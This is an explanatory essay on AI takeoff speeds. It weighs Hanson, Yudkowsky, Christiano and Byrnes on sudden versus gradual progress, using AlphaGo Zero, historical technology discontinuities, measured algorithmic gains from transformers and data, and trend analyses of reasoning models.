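Hanson is right that Go is narrow, since AlphaGo Zero's skill was no use for writing or science. The broad systems that came later were language models, which learned mostly by imitating human text, while AlphaGo Zero learned without imitating humans. But Yudkowsky has a point about speed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, notes from a published chart that one version of the program went from about the level of the 1,000th best human to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of training. By hour 40 it had used a little less than three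 times as much computation as it had by hour 15. He warns that comparing two moments in one training run can make progress look faster than it is, and Go programs in general took many years to pass through the human range. AlphaGo Zero therefore shows that once researchers have found a simple method, it can pass human level very quickly on a task with clear rules and unlimited practice.

### A new paradigm with a simple core

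Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, expects something similar with general intelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence and that a very different kind of AI will. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm made of about 100 million repeating units. The design of the whole brain fits in a fairly small genome, and humans invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to that design, so an algorithm with these abilities must exist.

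Byrnes guesses that once the new method does impressive things that language models can't, it would take between 0 and 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence, compared with millions in the scenario *AI 2027*. He expects this research to take two years at most, and he doesn't rule out a single training run that reaches both milestones in the same week. He also guesses that a single gaming graphics chip would be enough to train a human-level system, using about a thousandth of the computation that companies used for language models in 2022.

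Byrnes's scenario does not require self-improvement. In terms of Bostrom's ratio of research effort to difficulty, most forecasters of a fast takeoff expect a huge increase in effort to overcome rising difficulty. Byrnes expects the difficulty to be low once researchers have the right method, so an ordinary amount of effort would be enough. AI that could do AI research would shorten only the last part of an already short process.

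Byrnes argues that most of the work would come before anyone noticed. Language models reach roughly human level easily by imitating people, but it is then unclear how to take them much further. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did with board games, so anything that stopped it from becoming superhuman would probably also have stopped it from becoming impressive. Byrnes challenges people who expect smooth progress to name a bottleneck that would let the system do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments.

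One objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable method already. Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with large potential profits, but he points to simple inventions that came surprisingly late, such as wheels on suitcases. He also cites the problem of inferring causes from data, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others set out a simple framework. These cases show that a simple idea can go undiscovered for a long time, but they are weak evidence that AI is missing one, and Byrnes himself relies more on the cortex.

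### How much computation separates good from superhuman?

Greenblatt, replying to Byrnes, expects researchers to develop a weaker, less efficient version of any new paradigm before a good one. The first useful version would probably need huge amounts of computing power. He expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a much bigger cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Developers could also combine the new method with language models and imitation of human data, which would make progress smoother.

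A simple core could also take a long time to develop. Greenblatt says a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, but developing them took many years of research. The brain might likewise depend on, say, 20 innovations. Researchers could have an impressive system after finding some of them and still need years to find the rest. Evolution works in small steps that are each useful, so a system with only some of the innovations should have some value too, although one of the 20 could still account for most of the gain.

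Greenblatt also disputes the comparison with AlphaZero, measuring skill in standard deviations among human Go players. He puts a skilled player about 2 standard deviations above the median and strongly superhuman play about 7.5 above it. AlphaZero seems to gain 2 to 4 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in computation, so going from skilled to strongly superhuman would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much computation. He expects AI more generally to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase when it is matching top humans. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much.

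How much a factor of 300 matters depends on how much hardware the first human-level version of the new method needs. If it needs one gaming chip, developers could easily buy 300, and the remaining gap could close in days. If it needs a whole frontier data centre, developers would have to wait for better efficiency, because nobody has 300 of those. At today's rate of about sixfold a year, a gain of 30 to 300 times would take two to three years. Much of the disagreement between Byrnes and Greenblatt is about how efficient the first working version would be.

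Byrnes answered that his estimate only covers the period after the new paradigm can do things that language models can't, and that weaker versions could exist for years before then without anyone caring. He compared language models to the older Go programs and the new paradigm to AlphaGo. Greenblatt replied that if that comparison holds, language models would automate a large share of human work before the new paradigm arrived, which would be very different from a small team surprising an unprepared world.

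Greenblatt's account is more plausible, because Byrnes gives no strong reason to expect the first working version to be anywhere near as efficient as the brain. Greenblatt gives only about a 3 per cent chance that a small team with very little computing power goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-resourced group has built powerful AI. His estimate for a jump worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress is higher, at about 10 per cent before AI can fully automate AI research and about 20 per cent at some point before AI is vastly superhuman. He thinks people in AI safety somewhat underrate this possibility.

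### What people would see before a jump

If Byrnes is right, the new paradigm will look unimportant until very late. Two years before superintelligence, it might run toy demonstrations or perhaps some robots, and few people would have heard of it. Language models would be better, cheaper and more widely used, but the world would otherwise be much as it is now. The new method's developers would need little money for chips, so they would have little reason to release a product early instead of improving it. Superintelligence might arrive before they finished testing.

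Yudkowsky also expects the last stage to come with little economic warning. In the 2021 exchange, he agrees that every breakthrough has precursors but denies that their effects must be proportionate, so an AI with 19 of the 20 crucial insights need not have 95 per cent of the final system's ability. He points out that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with nearly all of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions. He therefore expects world output to stay on its usual trend until shortly before the end, whereas Christiano expects it to double within a four-year period before then.

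The enormous investment in AI is some evidence against a jump from obscurity, because people who expected smoother progress predicted that investment and Yudkowsky did not. Greenblatt thinks this should lower the odds of such a jump by about a factor of two. Someone who thought a sudden jump 50 per cent likely would lower that to 33 per cent, but someone who started at 90 per cent would still be at 82 per cent.

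Smooth trends in AI performance are weak evidence for a similar reason. Suppose that very large insights arrive at random, at some average rate, and that AI has gone 15 years without one. The table gives the probability of a gap that long.

| Average time between very large insights | Chance of none in 15 years |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 per cent |
| 20 years | 47 per cent |
| 50 years | 74 per cent |

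A smooth record is strong evidence against such insights being common, but it does little to rule out a future one. The trends also mostly describe existing methods. In a July 2026 addition, Byrnes argues that, to the extent that language models have improved through a long series of small algorithmic gains, this is because they depend so heavily on data and computing power. He doesn't expect the same pattern in brain-like AI.

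This makes the view hard to refute with trends, but it also means trends can't support it. Experiments with new methods would be more informative. Byrnes points out that children who grow up without a grammatical language can create one together, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with a new sign language. A language model that had never seen grammatical text would not do this. If a small system that used little compute did something similar, that would be much better evidence for a simple core of intelligence than anything so far.

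## Does AI capability build up from many small advances?

On the cumulative view, AI capability builds up from many small improvements, none of them decisive. People often believe this from a vague sense that technology moves gradually, but there is also an argument for it. A capable AI system needs many separate things, such as training methods, good data and knowledge of particular subjects. A system with only some of them is still useful, so companies sell it and keep improving it. Many people look for these improvements because they are valuable, and nobody gets far ahead with a single discovery. Each new system should therefore be only a little better than the previous best.

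Small improvements can still add up quickly. Developers now increase training efficiency roughly sixfold a year, which would take about 37 improvements of 5 per cent each, or one every ten days. If AI researchers found such improvements ten times as often, efficiency would rise about 60-millionfold in a year, even though no single improvement exceeded 5 per cent. So if capability builds up from many small advances, that is a reason to doubt a sudden jump but not a fast takeoff.

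### Hanson on getting the details right

Hanson thinks competence consists mostly of detailed content. Tomasik quotes his 2014 post "I Still Don't Get Foom", which draws on nine years Hanson spent as an AI researcher, ending twenty years earlier. In that time he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference" compared with other reasonable choices. He says that in most big systems, architecture (the overall design) matters much less than getting lots of details right.

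If AI capability does build up from many small advances, a small project would struggle to pull ahead of the world by becoming better at learning in general. Hanson says it would have to become much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, similarly argues that people have to specialise as knowledge grows. To lead in every area, a project would have to hire experts in every area, and it would then no longer be small.

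Tomasik had a similar experience with machine learning, where the choice of algorithm mattered less than the data. He attributes much of Google's success in search to its huge number of users. Their searches include even rare queries and spelling mistakes, and a newcomer can't make up for lacking that data with a better idea.

Language models are evidence against part of Hanson's argument. Developers trained one network on a vast amount of text, and it improved at translation, programming and many other things together, so they did not have to work on hundreds of kinds of learning one at a time. In 2021, Yudkowsky cited the breadth of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as evidence that Hanson had been wrong. Hanson and Tomasik were still right that competence requires a lot of detailed content, but a fairly simple method could collect it automatically, given enough data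 and computing power. Small projects usually can't afford that much computing power, so Hanson's conclusion about them has held up better than his reason for it.

The transformer is the obvious counterexample to his remark about architecture. Christiano guessed in 2021 that an older kind of network with some routine fixes would lag the transformer by about a factor of three at modelling language. If that means three times the computation, the gap equals about seven months of progress at today's rate. That is a lot for one idea, but much less than a jump from below human level to far above it. The gap is probably wider at the scale of today's training runs, since the transformer's advantage grows with computation.

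### Partial systems are useful

Bostrom suggests that an AI might cross a threshold in reading ability and then suddenly absorb everything on the internet. Tomasik replies that reading ability develops gradually. Before an AI could read like a ten-year-old, there would be one that read like a six-year-old, and its developers would already have given it the internet. Even earlier, a cruder program could have used a version of the internet simplified for it. Companies have good reason to do this early, because even a modest gain may win customers.

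Tomasik was right about this. Developers trained language models on enormous amounts of internet text when the models still understood very little of it, and the models learned to read through that training. By the time they could read well, no large body of unread text was left to give them a sudden boost.

He makes the same argument about general intelligence. He doubts that it depends on a set of components that must all be in place before any of it works. If a system lacks one component, developers can fill the gap with human labour or a specialised program until they find something better. He therefore expects partly general AI to upend society many times before anyone builds a fully human-level system.

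Partial systems would also reduce the advantage of the first AI that can improve itself. A commenter whom Tomasik quotes points out that human programmers' tools would already include everything developers know how to build into a near-human AI to help it write software. The AI would therefore be competing with people whose tools are almost as good as it is, rather than with the unaided programmers in most stories about a sudden takeoff. AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them, so this part of the argument looks strong.

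Tomasik also rejects Bostrom's suggestion that an AI's progress could go unnoticed until it passed a threshold. He argues that the public might miss it, but the developers would "live and breathe performance numbers". However, they would see progress only in what they measure. If ability depends on the product of several components, the numbers could stay low while most of the components improved.

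Tomasik's appeal to evolution is less convincing, because engineers don't share its limits, as the example of the copied steam engine showed. His argument depends on partial versions of general intelligence being useful. They have been so far, but the argument wouldn't apply to a new method that was useless until nearly complete.

### Somebody builds a slightly worse version first

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano has taken over from Hanson as the main defender of gradual progress, but he doesn't rely on Hanson's picture of intelligence. He disagrees with many of Hanson's claims about messy systems with many parts, and thinks they distract from a stronger argument about how people develop technology.

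In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that somebody will build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one, because it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something. The slightly worse AI would still transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the incredibly intelligent AI would bring. So the transformation should be well under way by the time the incredibly intelligent AI arrives.

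Competition for profit makes this more than a truism. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that only transformed the world, because they would have made enormous profits in those six months. For the same reason, he expects the first AI that can learn any subject to be slow or expensive.

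He applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. If one AI could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, an AI that could do it in a month should have existed years earlier. In 2021, he suggested that the time required might halve every year. On that assumption, an AI that needed two years would appear about 13 years before one that needed two hours, and would finish long before the faster one existed.

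Christiano also doubts that AI systems would take over AI research only once they were vastly faster at it than people. If human researchers double AI's abilities every year, AI systems should overtake them when they too can double those abilities in about a year, well before they can do it in ten seconds. Community-level AI arrives when AI systems reach that one-year doubling time.

The acceleration could still be extreme. Christiano sketched a series of doublings that take a year each while people do the research, then six months and three months once AI does it. If the times kept halving, all the doublings after AI took over the research would fit into one year. He considered this scenario, in which AI has little economic effect before it takes over the research, unlikely but coherent.

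### Near misses that achieve almost nothing

Yudkowsky used his Bitcoin example to argue that a slightly worse version of a technology may have little effect. In the 2021 exchange, he also denied that the worse version has to come years earlier. Fermi's pile sustained a chain reaction only an hour after there was a pile that almost did. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, their first powered aeroplane, but none flew at a fifth of its speed.

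Christiano replied that the Flyer was not worth much. Aeroplanes changed the world only after engineers had made them far better, and by then aviation was an industry with many competitors. The small immediate payoff also explains why so few people were trying to build an aeroplane. He agrees that a tiny, neglected field can make sudden progress, but he expects this to become rarer as the stakes rise and more people join in.

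Yudkowsky's comparison works only if the first AI of a new kind is powerful immediately, or becomes powerful before an industry can grow up around it. He expects this because an AI, unlike an aeroplane, could improve itself. His case for rapid growth after the first success therefore rests on self-improvement rather than on the Flyer, which shows only that a machine can go abruptly from not flying to flying.

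Nuclear weapons fit Yudkowsky's view better, since the first ones were enormously powerful. Christiano calls them about the most extreme case among known technologies. But the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, took years and tens of billions of dollars. Christiano estimates that the United States accounted for about 35 per cent of the world's spending on munitions, so the bombs came from a country that was already a major power. Yudkowsky answered that he worries more about AI than about nuclear weapons because he expects AI to differ from earlier technologies.

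He also argued that AI progress may not show up in the economy. If an AI designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, patients gain little when approval takes years. A self-driving car that handles 99 per cent of situations is almost worthless if it isn't allowed on the road without a driver. AI could therefore become much more capable with little economic effect, until it was capable enough to get around these obstacles.

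Christiano thought Yudkowsky was looking at the wrong industries. He expected the early gains in chips, factories, robots, data centres and AI research itself, where there are fewer regulatory barriers. Yudkowsky accepted that rapid improvement throughout chip manufacturing would matter much more to a takeoff than he usually assumed. Programming now seems to support Christiano's view. Companies didn't need a regulator's permission to let AI write their code, and they started doing this well before AI could run the whole research process.

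### How crowded fields miss things

Christiano's argument also assumes that investors and researchers will look in the right places. Yudkowsky thinks they often don't. Companies were spending billions on better software when DeepMind developed AlphaGo, but he points out that no other team of about 15 people with as much computing power was trying to build a similar program. Even if AI became a trillion-dollar industry, the decisive system could likewise come from a neglected project.

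Christiano replied that Go had attracted little investment, so a large laboratory could easily overtake the small efforts that had set the previous standard. When he worked through the ratings, though, he estimated that AlphaZero, a later version of AlphaGo, was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend, up from his first estimate of about five. Low investment may still explain a gap of that size.

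A commenter objected more generally that Christiano's prediction depends on what counts as a field. Few people were trying to build aeroplanes when the Wright brothers succeeded, but many were working on flight, including balloons and airships. Small start-ups regularly beat large companies in markets that look crowded. After any surprise, a defender of gradual progress could say the winner had been working in a small field of its own.

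Christiano answered that start-ups that suddenly leap towards a technological goal account for a very small share of all technological progress. He also said that a new technology is usually worse than the old one at first, so in a large industry, people notice it and invest heavily before it overtakes the old one. Another commenter added that a fair comparison has to include all the start-ups that failed. If start-ups as a group returned 100 per cent while the rest of the economy returned 5 per cent, large companies would clearly be missing something, but if start-ups returned 10 per cent, the difference might just be compensation for risk.

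Christiano's point about investment is the better answer because people can check it in advance, without arguing about where a field begins and ends. He expects any new approach to AI that will overtake language models to attract a great deal of money while it is still worse than they are. Byrnes expects almost nobody to care about his new paradigm at that stage. The amount of early funding would therefore be useful evidence, although a lack of it could also mean that no such paradigm exists.

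Yudkowsky objected that Christiano's argument needs more than the premise that valuable technology usually takes a lot of work. Powerful AI would also have to be so expensive that several companies first spend, say, a tenth of the full amount, and that smaller sum would have to produce something very useful. He noted that 20 or 200 people can sometimes do the work, and that core research teams often scale badly beyond about 50. Today's frontier models fit Christiano's premises well, but it is much less certain that their eventual successors will.

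### What they would bet on

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept citing surprises such as AlphaGo as evidence for his view without saying what he expected next. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, including benchmark scores, wages and the income from AI products. They did find some differences in their predictions.

| Before takeoff | Christiano in 2021 | Yudkowsky in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
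| Income from AI coding tools | Quickly reaches something under $10 million a year, then doubles yearly | Could stagnate for five years, or leap within two |
| Money going into AI | Probably trillions of dollars | Hard to reconcile with his model |
| World economy | Very likely grows 10 per cent in some year | Possible, but he would count it towards Christiano's view |
| AI research | AI gradually takes over | The world probably ends before AI does all of it |

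The growth in investment and the gradual automation of AI research have so far fit Christiano's view, but his figures for coding tools look much too low. Doubling every year from $10 million would give only $320 million after five years, a small fraction of what Anthropic alone now spends on computing in a quarter. A steeper but smooth rise would still fit his argument, though Yudkowsky had also allowed for rapid adoption.

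Yudkowsky and Christiano made the same predictions on many other questions, and both would extrapolate an established trend over the next few years. Yudkowsky predicted that AI would pass through the range of human ability faster in each new field, as it had in Go compared with chess. Christiano also expected AI to pass through that range in years, rather than the decades it had taken in those games. Both thought a very good machine translation product was within reach. Christiano thought Google would probably build it, while Yudkowsky was less sure who would.

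A research result in November 2021 provided a small test of Yudkowsky and Christiano's disagreement. EfficientZero, a program that learns to play Atari video games, needed only 100,000 frames of play, while DeepMind's MuZero had trained on 200 million, although MuZero reached a higher standard. Yudkowsky first suggested that this might falsify Christiano's view. But the writer Gwern estimated from a graph that MuZero would need only about four times as many frames as EfficientZero to match its results. Christiano guessed that the two previous advances had been fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold gain was not unusual. DeepMind published a similar result almost immediately, and Yudkowsky conceded the point.

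He added that people should judge the two views over a longer period, because even a world with sudden jumps looks smooth most of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a year without a major jump is 95 per cent on Christiano's view and 85 per cent on Yudkowsky's. Five years without a jump would shift the odds towards Christiano by a factor of only about 1.7, while a single year with one would shift them towards Yudkowsky by a factor of three. This helps explain why one video-game result could settle so little.

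*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano expected gradual progress but still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In comments on the exchange, he put the chance of the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky imagines at about 10 to 20 per cent.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who took part, identified what may be their main disagreement. At some point, AI becomes able to reach superintelligence on its own, given enough time. Yudkowsky expects the time needed to be short from the start. Christiano expects it to be so long at first that people would still improve AI faster. If Christiano is right, there should be a period of years when AI systems can do AI research without human help, but more slowly than the human research community.

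## How large have the steps been, in AI and in other technologies?

Examples such as the Wright Flyer and Bitcoin cannot show how often technologies jump, because anyone can pick examples to suit either view. The most systematic count is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group kept expanding until 2020. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If an invention now takes it to 800, the record has gained 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the previous rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

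The researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years in 38 trends from about 21 areas of technology. They called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and the 39 bigger ones large. Only 14 of the large jumps were also robust, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new record departed from it. Ten events produced all 14.

Nuclear weapons were one of the clearest cases of a large step. They brought about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. Another was the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, which brought 2,085 years of progress in the speed of sending a short message across the ocean.

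In both cases, whether there was a jump depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons brought no clear jump in the energy a government could buy per dollar, although the evidence on cost is weak. In telecommunications, the researchers also tracked how much information a link could carry multiplied by how far it could carry it, and found no jump equal to even ten years of progress between 1840 and 2015.

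### What base rate follows?

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large, robust jump. That share is something like an upper bound for technologies in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says they started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced discontinuously. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. It supposes that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would reduce the share to 8 per cent.

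These shares also cover long histories. The average trend had about 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which gives about a 2 per cent chance of one in any twenty years. But rates per year are unreliable because some trends include many centuries with hardly any data. Counting by new data points avoids some of this problem, and about one in 70 of them was a large, robust jump.

Either way, jumps worth a century of progress are rare, but this is limited evidence about AI because a century is a very demanding standard in a fast-moving field. Training efficiency now improves about sixfold a year, and at that pace even a ten-year jump would be a 60-millionfold improvement. A two-year jump would be 36-fold, which could matter a great deal, but AI Impacts did not count jumps that small. Its data therefore cannot confirm or refute Greenblatt's estimate of about a 20 per cent chance of a jump of at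 least two years at some point before AI is vastly superhuman.

The investigation found no jump of ten years in either of the two AI trends it included. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest won in 2012 by AlexNet, the neural network often credited with starting the current AI boom. AlexNet could be compared with only two years of earlier results, so the chess result is more useful.

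### How little the small improvements explain

Researchers can measure an innovation's effect on language models by training a model with and without it, which is better than studying old records.

Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which innovations were responsible. They began with ablation experiments, in which they swapped single components of a small modern transformer for older versions and measured how much more computation the altered model needed to reach the same score. These components included the optimiser, which adjusts the network during training, and the method of encoding each word's position in the text.

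Most of the innovations saved a factor of less than 1.5, and a handful saved about 2. Their benefits also overlapped. The separate gains, including the gain from replacing the older type of network with a transformer, multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement, but making all the changes together produced a 7.9-fold improvement.

Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for three changes they had not tested: better data (about threefold), better ways of splitting text into tokens (about 1.6-fold) and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token (about twofold). Combined with the changes they had tested, the total was about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

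### An idea that matters more at larger scale

The researchers' proposed explanation is that some innovations become more valuable as training runs grow. They trained transformers and LSTMs, which were the leading networks for language before 2017, at a range of small sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets typical of notable models in 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

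The gap widens because the transformer improves faster than the LSTM as computation increases. Each tenfold increase in computation cut excess error by about 14 per cent for the LSTM and 19 per cent for the transformer. Excess error is the error above the minimum that any model could reach on the same text. The difference between the two rates compounds with each further tenfold increase. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical old method and new method, and assumes that the new one is only twice as efficient in a small test.

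| Computation (small test = 1) | Excess error, old method | Excess error, new method | Extra computation the old method needs to match the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.82 | 2 times |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.49 | 12 times |
| 10,000 | 2.16 | 1.62 | 71 times |
| 1 million | 1.59 | 1.06 | about 430 times |
| 100 million | 1.16 | 0.69 | about 2,500 times |

Now suppose someone else finds a tweak that makes the old method three times as efficient at every scale. In the small test, the tweak looks better than the new method. In the largest run, the tweak still improves efficiency by a factor of three, but the new method improves it by a factor of 2,500.

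The innovations that Gundlach and colleagues studied give a combined 3,360-fold gain when extrapolated to the training runs of 2023. Because the gains multiply, the fairest way to measure each innovation's share is to count the doublings it contributed.

| Source of the gain | Size | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 8.5 | 72 per cent |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 16 per cent |
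| Everything else | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 12 per cent |

The second row refers to a 2022 correction to an influential analysis that had led developers to make their models too large for the amount of training text. The correction also matters more in bigger runs, so two changes that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of the doublings. In a small run of 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only about 20-fold.

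This also undermines the usual way of stating the speed of algorithmic progress. If developers invented nothing new and kept training the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer with more and more computation, their efficiency would appear to grow by about 63 per cent a year compared with an LSTM, but would stay at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

### How reliable is the 72 per cent?

The exact share is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the experiments are about five orders of magnitude smaller than the training runs they are applied to. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by making the difference between the two slopes 25 per cent larger or smaller. With the measured results at 10^16 operations held fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes supplied most of it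 in every test. However, researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

Some of the other innovations may also be bigger than they look in small experiments. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies of mixture-of-experts designs that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold in larger runs, and the gains were still growing with scale. Gains that large would make the transformer's share smaller, but mixture-of-experts would then be another single design change that contributed a lot.

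Data is the biggest omission. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models that paired published designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and tested them mainly with multiple-choice questions. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The 2019 design, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so this result is consistent with the finding about transformers. It suggests that once developers had the transformer, they gained more from collecting and filtering text than from redesigning the network. The result may not hold for frontier models, since Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large networks. They also argue that efficiency understates the value of the later design work, much of which made very large training runs possible.

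OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and a program called nanochat can now train a model that matches it for $73. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) roughly divides this 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from better data. The division is a guess, but no single advance is likely to explain the whole saving.

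### One large idea, spread over years

These results support the view that large insights drive progress. One idea produced most of the measured gain, while years of smaller changes to the network added little. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been more punctuated than smooth trends suggest, with rare design changes separated by long periods of refinement.

Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and the 2022 correction, better learning algorithms have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018. He thinks this suggests that researchers quickly get close to the limit of whatever approach they are using. If so, a new paradigm would not need thousands of person-years of small improvements before it became powerful. He admits that he is no expert on language models and that the analogy is not terribly strong evidence. A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly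 contradicts your claims*, lists many later innovations that he left out, including an optimiser called Muon, which alone gives about a twofold gain.

However, the transformer delivered only part of its 352-fold gain when it appeared in 2017. Its advantage then was about 77-fold, or roughly four years of progress at the average rate Ho and colleagues estimated. That is a large step, and much larger than Christiano's guess of a factor of three, though he allowed the older network some routine fixes. The rest of the gain came gradually as companies paid for bigger training runs, so a rival who knew about the transformer in 2017 could not have had the full benefit without buying as much computing power as companies were using in 2023.

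So a large insight can produce a smooth trend if people find it early, but it could produce a jump if they find it late. If nobody had thought of the transformer until 2023, the first company to try one in a frontier training run would have gained a factor of several hundred at once, because the chips would already have been there. This is another example of hardware overhang, and slopes that differ with scale make it more plausible.

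Forethought thinks such an idea would become harder to miss over time. By 2026, even a badly built transformer might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so its inventors would not need much skill or luck to notice the improvement. The 2022 correction supports this, because the mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, and researchers corrected it soon afterwards. But some ideas might make small models worse and help only large ones, and then nobody would have much reason to pay for the large test. People also did find both the transformer and the 2022 correction, so these examples can't show how many ideas remain undiscovered.

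Improvements inside AI companies seem to vary widely in size. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that every frontier company regularly finds ways to get more out of its computing power, frequently by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes about 2 and occasionally about 10. It takes about 13 of the smallest gains to equal one of the largest. Amodei doesn't give the ratio of small gains to large ones. Most of a company's progress would come from the small gains if it found 50 of them for every large one, but from the large gains if it found only five. Byrnes also suspects that some of these gains only keep a growing stock of chips working properly. Adding those gains to the growth in computing power would count them twice.

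### Did reasoning models bring a jump or a steeper trend?

Reasoning models are the best recent test of whether a single new approach can produce a measurable jump in AI capabilities. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, after training them by reinforcement learning. Other companies soon released their own.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked at four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score; METR's measure of the longest tasks that AI can do; an index of mathematics tests; and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On every measure except WeirdML, the best description was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models.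 The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

There was therefore both a jump and a change of slope. A later analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to September 2026, makes it possible to estimate the size of each. On the index, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, the best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year and the best reasoning models by 14. When o1-preview came out, the trend line for reasoning models was about 5 points above the line for non-reasoning models, which is about nine months of progress at the old pace.

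By June 2026, the reasoning line was about 18 points above where the old trend would have been. The initial jump accounts for about a quarter of this gap and the steeper slope for the rest. The exact size of the jump is uncertain because individual models differ from either line by a few points.

The jump was bigger on tests that suit reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared o1 with GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, on three mathematics and science tests. GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much training computation to match o1. A tenfold gain takes about 15 months at today's rate of algorithmic progress.

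Reasoning models may not fully explain the steeper trend. A fit discussed in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts the start of the faster growth in task length in February or March 2024, months before o1-preview, and several models without built-in reasoning are on the faster trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024 on its own index but to October 2024 on METR's measure. Companies were also using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer then, and the data are not enough to separate the effects of these changes.

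The acceleration may also be narrower than it looks. The three measures that sped up depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies train for. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

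Other technologies have also had a modest jump followed by faster progress. In 1987, a new material raised the highest known temperature for superconductivity by 140 years of progress, by AI Impacts' count. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. The aircraft speed record jumped by 19 years of progress in 1956, then rose by 129 miles per hour a year, compared with 16 before. Such discoveries can matter mostly because they give people a new series of smaller improvements to make. This seems to best describe reasoning models so far. They are evidence that new approaches matter, but a gain of nine to fifteen months is far from a leap past human ability.

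### Whose predictions fared better?

People have also tried to settle the argument by checking Hanson's and Yudkowsky's predictions against what happened. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post, goes through their collected debate from 2008 to 2013 and picks out the predictions on which there was already good evidence. It scores each one by whose followers would have been more surprised by the outcome.

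| Question | Who did better, according to the post |
|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no |
| Would AI arrive before emulations of human brains? | Yudkowsky, who thought so |
| Would AI systems find it easy to share what they had learned? | Hanson, who said yes |
| Would an improvement in one AI project help the others? | Hanson, who said yes |
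| Would algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson, who doubted it |
| Would AI need the knowledge people have built up? | Unclear, perhaps slightly Hanson |
| Would progress come from many small insights? | Probably Hanson, who said yes |

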